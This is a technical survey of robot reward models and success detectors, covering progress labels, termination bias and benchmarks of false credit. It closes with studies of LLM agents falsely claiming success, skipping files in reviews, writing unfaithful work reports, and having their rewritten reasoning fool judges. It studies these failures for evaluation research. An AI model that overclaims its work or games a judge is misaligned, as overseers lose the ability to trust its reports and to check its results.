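*ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained on synthetic failures systematically overestimate progress in real ones. It instead uses recordings in which a human operator takes over from a failing robot. Within the stage of the task where the takeover happens, it labels frames before the takeover as failure and frames after it as recovery.

Their model compares two frames and predicts their relative progress, which is the signed time between them divided by $H$, the largest gap in training. If $H$ is 50 frames, two frames 10 frames apart in an expert demonstration have a relative progress of 0.2, or −0.2 in reverse order. For a frozen robot, relative progress should be close to 0 however long it waits.

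It might seem natural to give every pair from a failure the negative of its time gap. For a stalled robot, two nearly identical frames would then have a label of −0.2 if they were 10 frames apart and −0.8 if they were 40 apart. The model would have to give different answers to what looks like the same question. Gu and colleagues instead use the loss

$$\max(0,\ \Delta + m)$$

where $\Delta$ is the predicted relative progress and $m$ a small positive margin. If $m$ is 0.1, a prediction of 0 has a loss of 0.1, while −0.1 and −0.8 both have a loss of 0. The loss therefore fixes the direction and leaves the amount open.

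This treats standing still before a takeover as slightly worse than neutral, even though the true change is about zero. That probably helps, because it discourages waiting. But the expert demonstrations still have exact time labels, so if an expert pauses for 10 frames, the model learns to count the pause as 10 frames of progress.

Takeovers could also mislead the model. If failures and recoveries came from separate recording sessions, the model might learn to recognise the session. Gu and colleagues draw both from the same recordings, and they never compare a frame before a takeover with one after it, because this would credit the robot with the human's repair. In a test recording of a robot making a whiskey sour, the predicted progress turned negative each time the robot failed to scoop the ice. Policies trained with the full method succeeded in 76.7% of whiskey sour attempts, compared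 with none for ordinary imitation. The full method also gave extra weight to difficult stages of the task, so the gain does not come from the progress labels alone.

*Event2Reward* keeps $t/T$ labels for ordinary successes but measures time up to the moment of completion instead of the end of the recording. For real attempts with a stall or setback, it drops the time labels and compares scores within the attempt. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.5 just before the robot stalls. During a temporary stall, later scores should stay at 0.5, within a tolerance. If the robot makes no further progress before the recording ends, the loss penalises any score above 0.5, including a score that rose to 0.8 only because time passed. If the robot drops the object, the score should fall by at least a set margin.

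Annotators need to identify only when such an event happens and which frames to compare. A language model and people working independently agreed on the main type of event in 87.56% of 8,146 attempts. In a controlled test on four simulated tasks, adding these comparisons to the time labels raised a policy's success rate, averaged over training, from 19.6% to 36.7%. Using the same extra recordings for preferences between whole attempts gave 19.4%. These preferences may not have helped because they do not show when progress stopped.

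Comparisons alone are not enough either, because a model trained further on only those labels gave almost the same score to every frame, with an average range of 0.0021 within an attempt. A nearly constant score is suitable during a stall, but it gives the robot nothing to learn from. Combining both kinds of label restored the range to 0.51. On attempts with an unrecovered setback, however, the model still satisfied only 54% of the required comparisons, up from 42% with time labels alone.

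### Rewards for staying and rewards for leaving

Time can also distort a policy's incentives, even when the score is reasonable. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries to maximise its return, the total reward over an episode (one attempt at the task). A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards stop when the episode ends, which is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever after.

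Suppose every step has the same reward $r$. Another $N$ steps are then worth

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r = 0.5$, 10 more steps are worth 4.8 and 100 more are worth 31.7, so if finishing the task ends the episode, the policy does better by not finishing. With $r = -0.5$, the same steps are worth −4.8 and −31.7, and stopping at once is worth 0, so the policy does best by ending the episode as soon as it can, even by failing if failure also ends it.

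*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this bias affects adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator network learns to tell an expert's actions from the policy's. The policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and another is $\log D$, which is never positive.

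Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The best possible discriminator compares how often each action occurs in the two sets of data:

| Action | Share of expert's actions | Share of looping policy's actions | $D$ | Reward $-\ln(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
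| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's return is $0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10$, or about 1.78. The loop's return is $0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10$, or about 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives no reward for going back, but the policy gains by repeating the step from 1 to 2. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for that step were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%.

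A reward that can be positive or negative can still encourage a policy to end episodes early. The related method AIRL uses the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that policies then commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

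Their repair is to learn a reward for what comes after the end. They add an absorbing state, which the policy enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and include it in both the expert's data and the policy's. If $r_a$ is the learned reward for each step in that state, the return from the final action at time $T$ becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

In the three-state example, the expert enters the absorbing state two steps before the looping policy. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two once they are there, $r_a$ is 0.69. If the other rewards stay the same, the expert's two extra steps in that state add about 1.35 to its return. This exceeds the loop's advantage of 0.66, so the expert's route now has the higher return. The value of stopping therefore depends on the demonstrations instead of being zero by accident. In a task where the expert never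 ends the episode, such as keeping a robot upright, the absorbing state appears only in the policy's data, so the discriminator learns to give it a low reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues let the learning algorithm estimate this value step by step because using the formula directly was much less stable. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the practical drawback that developers have to modify each environment so that it continues after its natural end.

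### The bonus on the last frame

Progress scores between 0 and 1 are also never negative, so a policy that collects the score at every step can gain by hovering near the goal. ReWiND rewards progress this way but adds a large bonus for success. In Meta-World, an episode lasts at most 128 steps and the bonus is 200. Hovering can earn no more than 128, so finishing is always better. On the real robots, the limit is 250 steps and the bonus is 125. Without discounting, hovering at a score of 0.9 for the whole episode would earn 225, more than the bonus. With the discount of 0.99 that the researchers used in simulation, it would earn less than 90, and finishing would again be better. Whether finishing earns more than hovering therefore depends on the bonus, the time limit and the discount together. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give a different reason for the bonus, which is to compensate for noisy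 progress scores.

When the robot practises a new task, it receives the bonus only if the task has succeeded, which a human supervisor judges on the real robots. In the earlier phase of training, when the policy learns from recorded demonstrations, the last frame of each demonstration receives the bonus without any check of what it shows. This is harmless if every demonstration ends in success, a reasonable assumption for the scripted demonstrations in Meta-World. But if a recording stops early, its last frame receives the bonus for an unfinished task, and the bonus is 200 times the highest possible progress score.

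ReWiND's progress score could not replace the human supervisor. ReWiND considered counting any score above a threshold as success but rejected this because the range of scores varied between unseen tasks. In simulation, the full system succeeded 79% of the time on eight new tasks, while a policy trained with the bonus alone stayed near zero. This result shows only that the progress score helps when combined with a reliable success signal.

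*Event2Reward* avoids payment for waiting in another way. It adds $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$ to the ordinary task reward at each step, where $p_t$ is the predicted progress. A robot that stands still at a steady 0.8 then loses 0.008 per step when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the model behaves like a clock and raises its prediction during the stall, the robot does earn something for waiting. But the method sets $p$ to zero in the absorbing state after the end, and the discounted terms then cancel to leave

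$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t) = \gamma^T p_T - p_0 = -p_0$$

The total depends only on the starting score, so any credit for waiting disappears by the time the robot reaches that state. Because the algorithm learns from individual steps, false progress can still distort what the policy learns, but it does not give a stalled attempt a higher total than a finished one.

### What the length of an episode reveals

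Even an unbiased method can benefit from information in the stopping rule. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, has a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". In many standard tests, an episode ends at success or failure, under a rule that someone designed by hand. CartPole ends when a pole falls over, so any constant positive reward teaches the policy to balance the pole. MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward teaches the policy to drive it there. A reward learner can therefore solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward.

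The warning cites a result from Kostrikov and colleagues in which an adversarial method reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. It also explains why the absorbing-state repair does not remove this advantage. The repair corrects the bias toward one sign, but the stopping rule still carries information about the task, which all methods can then use equally well. The library's developers recommend running every episode for a fixed number of steps. By default, the software reports an error if someone uses episodes of varying length to train a reward from preferences or to run either of two adversarial methods.

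ReWiND's simulated episodes end at success, to mimic a person resetting a real robot. The poor result with the bonus alone suggests that ending episodes at success was not enough to solve the tasks. On a real robot, however, a person or a program has to judge when the stain is gone or the cup is on the plate. If a learned success detector does this, any false detection also stops the robot before the task is done.

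## How often robot reward models credit unfinished tasks

Robot reward models differ widely in how often they give a failed attempt a success-level score. The most detailed measurements come from RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues published in November 2026. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, and their failures were not staged. Some videos show the same attempt from another camera or pair it with a narrower instruction, so there are fewer attempts than videos.

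The researchers tested 27 evaluators, their word for anything that scores an attempt. Nineteen came from 14 specialised reward-modelling methods, seven were general vision-language models, and one was a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

Annotators divided each instruction into units, such as placing one of several objects, and marked the moments when the robot completed, failed or undid a unit. A program used these marks to score the state of the task at each moment, so the score falls when the robot undoes earlier progress. In one attempt to put books back, the robot knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the score dropped to 0. A running total of completed actions would have ended at 0.25. The two scoring methods gave different final values in over a third of the attempts.

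The benchmark has four suites, each of which separates the result from a cue that usually accompanies it:

| Suite | What the compared videos share | What should decide the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The right motion | Whether the motion had its effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A successful grasp, carry and release | The right object, destination and order | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket |
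| Persistence/Reversal | A result achieved at some point | Whether the result still holds | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over |
| Visibility | The same attempt | Whether the camera shows the outcome | A wrist camera faces the front of the drawer being filled |

Attempts that fit the first three suites are rare in ordinary recordings, so the researchers sought them out. Error rates on those suites therefore show where evaluators are weak, but they could make these errors much less often in everyday use.

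### False credit on failed attempts

Liang and colleagues measured false credit on 34 failed attempts from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites. A failed attempt received false credit if it scored at or above the median final score that the evaluator gave to fully completed attempts at the same task. For example, if three completed attempts at wiping a table scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a failed attempt would receive false credit if it scored 0.8 or above.

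Robometer estimates progress for eight video frames in one pass, while the method from *TOPReward* (2026) scores a video by the probability that a general model assigns to a particular answer about the task.

| Evaluator | What it outputs | False credit |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | A grade from 1 to 5 for the attempt | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Percentage complete at each frame | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Percentage complete at each frame | 9% |
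| Robometer-4B | Progress at each frame | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Percentage complete at each frame | 12% |
| Jev 1.14 | Probabilities of five levels of completion | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | Progress at key moments | 50% |
| TOPReward | Probability of an answer | 56% |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | Change between pictures | 56% |
| LRM-8B | Progress from one frame at a time | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | Running total of changes between frames | 72% |

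About half of the completed attempts reach the median. An evaluator whose scores were unrelated to the outcome would therefore credit about half of the failures, and the evaluators from VLAC-Cut downward did no better. Ties can raise the rate, because a score equal to the median counts as reaching it. This may have affected LRM-8B, whose output stayed the same on 73% of the steps where the task state changed.

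With only 34 failures, one attempt changes the rate by 3 percentage points. If the attempts are independent, a measured rate of 9% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 23%, and a rate of 50% has an interval of about 34% to 66%. The gap between the two groups of evaluators is therefore probably real, but the order within each group could easily change with more data. A similar gap appeared on 33 attempts that completed none of the task. The rates were 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 18% for Flora-Rewarder and 21% for Robometer, compared with 58% for TOPReward and Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B and 76% for LRM-8B.

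Some of the high rates may be partly due to how the researchers ran the evaluators. Robo-Dopamine takes three camera views, but in this test the researchers gave it the same view three times. It tracked changes in the task state better when it also received the other camera views.

TOPReward had done far better in its developers' test, with an AUROC of 0.939 on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. That test combined several prompts with a yes-or-no question about the full video. Liang and colleagues used only the log-probability of the answer, which they measured after successively longer parts of the video and rescaled between a minimum and a maximum. If each video is rescaled separately, any attempt whose last score is its highest ends at the maximum, even if it failed.

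### A clock as a control

Value-order correlation (VOC) is the usual measure of whether later frames of a successful attempt score higher. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any real evaluator's.

The control scored zero on detecting falls in the task state because its output never goes down. It also scored zero on ranking attempts by how much of the task they completed because it gives every attempt the same final value. It would give false credit to every failure under the median rule.

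To test for falls, the researchers compared scores one second apart wherever the task state had changed. This gave 17,381 steps, of which 1,702, or 9.8%, were falls. Precision, $P$, is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall, $R$, is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An evaluator that answered "fall" at every step would have a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.18. Several specialised evaluators scored about the same or lower:

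| Evaluator | VOC | Precision on falls | Recall of falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
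| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 0.120 | 0.285 | 0.169 |

The general models in this table received the whole video at once. They seldom reported a fall in task state that had not happened, but they missed about three quarters of the real ones. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, its recall rose to 0.355 and its precision dropped to 0.326. Most specialised evaluators instead raised frequent false alarms. The median one predicted a fall on 25% of the steps where the task state was rising.

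RoboReward, which grades an attempt from 1 to 5, had a high VOC but the lowest F1 on falls. Its grades are too coarse to register most changes. A high VOC is therefore weak evidence that a model will lower its score when something goes wrong.

Liang and colleagues also looked at 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or ended short of completion. For each attempt, they checked whether each evaluator's output correlated more closely with elapsed time or with the task state. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with elapsed time was higher on most attempts. It was higher on 75% of attempts for Robometer and about 70% for RoboReward and Flora-Rewarder, but only 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

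The gap between the two correlations was usually small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. The result also doesn't prove that the evaluators were measuring time. The task state still improves during much of a failed attempt, so a model that judged the pictures but overlooked setbacks would also produce a rising score.

### Setbacks that look like progress

Some setbacks were much harder to detect than others. About half of the declines in the task state occurred at the end of a failed attempt at a step, and another 704 followed a drop or a failed release. Far fewer followed the loss of something the robot had already achieved (66), a placement at the wrong destination (54), or an action that had no effect (15).

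An evaluator that often predicts falls will catch some by chance. The researchers therefore compared each evaluator's recall for each cause with its overall rate of predicting falls. General models' recall for drops and failed releases was 10 to 36 percentage points above that overall rate. For wrong destinations, it was at most 4 points above. When given whole videos, these models detected at most 6% of the wrong placements.

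Robometer and VLAC-2B detected wrong placements at rates 19 points above their overall rates, but no specialised evaluator detected more than half of them. A dropped object looks like a setback, but placing an object in the wrong basket involves the same grasp, carry and release as a correct placement, so the evaluator has to compare the destination with the instruction. In one video of a wrong-basket placement, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress.

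Motion without an effect can also raise a score. In one video, a robot made a watering motion without watering the plant, and the watering can later tipped over. The researchers plotted scores from nine evaluators, and six of them kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

Evaluators were better at detecting when a robot undid its own work. Robometer detected 55% of these losses and Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-8B detected 68%. VLAC-Cut detected only 15%, although it had the highest F1 on falls among the specialised evaluators that used one camera. All 66 losses came from seven attempts, so a few unusual videos could greatly affect these figures.

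Missing evidence caused errors in both directions. The benchmark includes 22 camera views that show nothing of the task. When general models compared two frames from these views, six of the seven reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. The prompt required them to choose between progress and regress, which may partly explain this. When the models received the whole video, their scores stayed nearly constant.

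An evaluator can also withhold credit for a finished task when the camera does not show it being completed. When a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the placement. None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report that the view was insufficient.

### Ranking whole attempts

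Evaluators that often miss setbacks can still be useful for choosing between finished attempts. Liang and colleagues ranked all attempts by each evaluator's final score and kept the top tenth. Every attempt kept with Robometer was a full success, compared with 93% for RoboReward, 90% for Flora-Rewarder and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A random selection would contain 47% full successes, so VLAC-8B, at 40%, did no better than random.

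For each of 28 tasks, the researchers also selected the attempt that each model scored highest. This was the most complete attempt 85% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol, 75% for Flora-Rewarder and 38% for TOPReward, compared with 44% for a random choice.

Filtering and selection only need an evaluator to give failed attempts lower final scores than successful ones, which it can do even if it misses a drop halfway through. RoboReward's low F1 on falls would make it a poor source of rewards at every step, but this matters little when it filters recordings. VLAC-Cut, by contrast, detected falls relatively well but gave false credit to half of the failures. The filtering result covers only the highest scores, so more failures could get through if a developer kept the top half of the attempts instead of the top tenth.

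### Success or failure across many sources

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026, tests only whether a detector can tell if a finished attempt succeeded. It contains 2,197 attempts from 12 real-world and two simulated sources, and 1,176 of the attempts are failures. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and people produced most of the others by staging them or editing recordings.

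The best of the 13 detectors, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma-4-31B-it followed at 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Five detectors trained specifically to recognise robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Each did worse than the general model it was based on, although for two the difference was 0.003 or less.

Results depended heavily on the kind of failure:

| Source | Failures | Best balanced accuracy | Average of 13 detectors |
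|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Staged errors in grasp, position or orientation | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| RoboArena | Policies that got about a quarter or half of the way | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| PhAIL | Mostly timeouts when moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| REASSEMBLE | Errors in assembly that depends on contact between parts | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Detectors did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved. They did little better than guessing on REASSEMBLE, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. Such details may occupy only a few dozen pixels. To test whether their small size was part of the problem, the researchers had a model locate the region needed to judge the outcome and cropped the video to it. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797. Removing the surroundings corrected 223 answers but made 160 others wrong.

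One source, REFLECT, consists of 30 scripted kitchen failures, so it gives a direct figure for how often a detector credits a failure, which the balanced accuracy of 0.77 does not. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of the failures in the main comparison and 17 in a later run with more deterministic settings. Gemma-4-31B-it recognised 22, and RoboReward-8B recognised none. These rates come from one small collection and may not apply to others.

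Navasardyan and colleagues report that detectors systematically lean toward answering "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. They base this on an informal reading of a small share of the errors, mostly those of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest detector whose reasoning they could read. In one case, the model's reasoning raised but did not resolve whether a toy was inside a drawer or just at its opening, and the model answered that the attempt had succeeded. In another, its reasoning described an apple as clearly visible in a bowl, although the robot had dropped the apple on the way and the bowl was empty. The lean is not universal, since ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" for almost everything.

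Gemma-4-31B-it's reasoning was longer on average when it was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464). The researchers take this as evidence that more reasoning does not remove the model's tendency to judge attempts successful. But the figures compare different attempts, and difficult videos could lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. The figures make it unlikely that the model was simply reasoning too little about hard cases, but they do not show how its answers would change if it reasoned for longer about the same video.

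Newer detectors can do much better on a familiar robot. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a detector reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts by SO-101 arms, a type of robot also in its training data. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the same attempts using only four frames from each. The best FailBench result on attempts from the same collection was 0.78, but FailBench used only one of the collection's policies, so the results aren't directly comparable.

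RoboJev's training examples of failure included successful recordings that Chen had cut short, which resemble unfinished tasks. But its balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups not in its robot training. The model it was built on scored 79.4% on those attempts, so the additional training didn't help there. Some recordings may not show enough for any judge to tell whether the task was completed. A person who labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets for Chen's test found 65 of the outcomes ambiguous.

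### The effect of stopping

These figures do not measure how many errors occur because the robot has stopped. A failed attempt with a high score may combine the right motions, a plausible final frame and a motionless arm, and any of these could have raised the score. To isolate the effect of stopping, an experiment would have to vary whether the arm is still, whether it has withdrawn or when the video ends, while keeping the task state the same. No known experiment has done this for a robot reward model.

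*RoboValue* includes 2,792 test recordings of 35 tasks, but none of its six types of recording is designed to show a robot that stalls or ends its attempt early. The closest type is "error continuation", in which the robot makes a mistake and continues the task without correcting it. This tests whether later motions raise the score of an attempt that has already gone wrong. *RoboValue* reports that models that did well at tracking forward progress could still respond poorly to setbacks, and shows an example in which the score a model gave rose again after the robot had failed to correct its error.

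The PhAIL recordings in FailBench are closer to unfinished attempts, because most of the failures are timeouts. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy of 0.89 suggests that a strong detector can often recognise these failures. But the sample has only 13 successes, and a robot that runs out of time may still be moving when the recording ends.

The other evidence about stopping comes from individual examples. *Robometer* shows predicted progress levelling off or fluctuating when a robot stalls, moves back and forth or stops too soon, so at least one reward model can respond correctly to such attempts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a judge's prompt. For a task in which a robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine, the rewritten prompt includes an instruction to ignore the arm's position and motion. This suggests that the arm can mislead a judge, but it doesn't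 show how often.

In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) ran a controlled experiment with a different cue. They showed general models short video clips in which the robot was losing progress, and added one line of text saying that it was advancing, without changing the frames. Among clips that each model had judged correctly without the text, the false line changed 32 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 verdicts, while a neutral line changed none. For Qwen3.7 Flash, the false line changed 17 of 74 and the neutral line 3. Gemini 3.8 Flash was less affected by the false line, which changed 16 of its 95 verdicts, while the neutral line changed 7.

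Zhao and Yang also had to check that a judge wasn't guessing from the length or position of a clip. In their sample, 97 of the 120 stretches with rising progress came from the start of a recording, compared with 3 of the 120 with falling progress, so a judge could have guessed many answers this way. They gave the judge credit for a falling stretch only if it called the stretch falling when the frames ran forward and rising when they ran backward. A judge that relied on clip length would give the same answer both times.

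The closest experiment on stillness tested policies rather than reward models. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), researchers paused robots whose policies use memory partway through their attempts. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object a set number of times. With a five-second pause early in the attempt, it succeeded in all 16 trials that required one pick, but in only 2 of 34 that required more. With a later pause, it succeeded in 25 of 26 trials that required one or two picks, but in only 1 of 24 that required at least three.

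The pause lowered the policy's success only when the robot still had to decide whether to continue, and hiding the pause from the policy restored its success. This is consistent with the policy stopping once the elapsed time in its memory reaches the usual length of the task. A reward model that learned to track elapsed time might make a similar mistake, but the experiment gives no error rate for reward models because these policies choose actions rather than score attempts.

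## How language-model judges respond to an agent's claim to be done

An LLM judge usually reads an agent's account of its work along with the record of its actions, so a false claim of success can affect the verdict. This section first covers general models prompted to act as judges. It ends with two kinds of trained scorer, a word-count detector and a code verifier, each under its own heading.

### How often agents claim success falsely

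Advani measured false success in 9,876 tau2-bench attempts by eight model families. Advani sorted the agents' closing messages in the 1,730 failed attempts using two sets of word patterns, one for claims of completion and one for admissions such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Failures that matched only the first set counted as false successes, those that matched only the second counted as honest failures, and the rest counted as unclear.

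| Domain | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The patterns can match a true statement about one part of a request, but a person who checked 100 of the attempts labelled as false successes agreed with 92 of the labels. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently, which may explain the low rate. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it has just 15 false successes.

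The AppWorld labels do not depend on wording. Advani compared the status field with the benchmark's own tests for the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail" in that field. Of the 1,879 failures with an explicit status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. These designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so 71% of the attempts they marked as successes had failed.

In tau2-bench, by contrast, there are 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. A judge that accepted every confident closing message there would usually be right, so it is tempting to rely on that cue.

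The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. In tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons before answering, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks on whether it had. For the older models tested on AppWorld, the range was 67% to 89%. False success was more common on the easiest AppWorld tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

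In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a narrower kind of claim. They asked agents to review sets of files, then checked the recorded tool calls to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted if the agent had read at least one distinctive line of it. The last two columns cover only runs in which the agent missed at least one file.

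| Model | Runs with a file unread | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
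| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |

Across all twelve models, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading in one of these two ways. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

False claims are also common in ordinary programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, an agent reported that its code change would create some missing database tables, but its routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. The user found the same errors after restarting the server.

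### Judging customer-service attempts

Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench attempts, split roughly equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. Advani converted each judge's verdict and confidence into a failure score. A verdict of "complete" with a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and "not complete" with the same confidence becomes 0.9. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones.

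| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All the agent's messages removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

A checklist of things to verify and an instruction to go through the attempt turn by turn did not help either, and no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. With about 100 attempts in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so many of these values are compatible with guessing. The most surprising result is that judges given the task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken, still could not reliably tell which attempts had gone wrong.

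### Do confident closings explain the errors?

Advani's explanation is that judges anchor on confident closing language. True and false successes both end with such language, so a judge that relied on it would give them similar scores.

When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges' AUROC was only 0.18 to 0.30, so in 70% to 82% of pairs, counting ties as half, the judge gave the false success more credit. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and so could a perfect judge, because both groups had failed and it could give them all the same failure score.

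Three judges gave failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower to attempts that ended with assertive language than to attempts that ended with admissions of failure. This is only a correlation, because attempts with different endings also differ in what the agent did. If the assertive group included true successes, those attempts deserved their lower scores.

For the third result, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 attempts that had contained an explicit admission of failure (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 39%). A false closing message can therefore change a verdict by itself, but in this test it usually did not.

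Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's, so the message is probably not the main source of error. It explains even less of the comparison with honest failures, where the range of 0.18 to 0.30 covers all five judges under five prompt conditions, including those without the closing message or without any of the agent's messages. Judges gave false successes more credit than honest failures even when they saw only the customer's requests and the tool records. One possible reason is that the agents in false successes had carried out more of the task, while an honest failure may show an early error or a transfer to a human.

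AppWorld has no closing messages, and Advani reports that judges failed there too, with a best AUROC of 0.537. But that test contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no true successes. A judge that correctly called all 200 attempts failures with equal confidence would have scored 0.5, so the test cannot show whether judges recognise false success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did give false successes more credit than honest failures, even with no confident language to read. Its AUROC was 0.368 when it saw only the list of software calls, and 0.289 when the prompt also included the task.

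Advani suggests this happens because judges treat longer sequences of calls as a sign of completion, but does not report how scores changed with length. However, on the easiest tasks, false successes averaged fewer calls than honest failures (23 versus 37). Honest failures also tended to repeat calls that write data or to restart after finishing, which judges may have treated as signs of trouble.

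The agent's closing message is one of several cues, and it can persuade a judge. Without it, a judge still has to determine from the records whether the agent reached the right result, and these judges did that poorly.

### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

Many agents write down their reasoning before each action, and judges often read this too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how much the reasoning affects judges, using nine judges that can read screenshots and 800 attempts by web agents. A language model rewrote the reasoning in failed attempts, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same.

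In one task, the agent had to book a hot-spring package starting on 30 March but clicked 31 March. The rewritten reasoning stated that the agent had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the attempt a failure with the original reasoning but a success with the rewritten reasoning.

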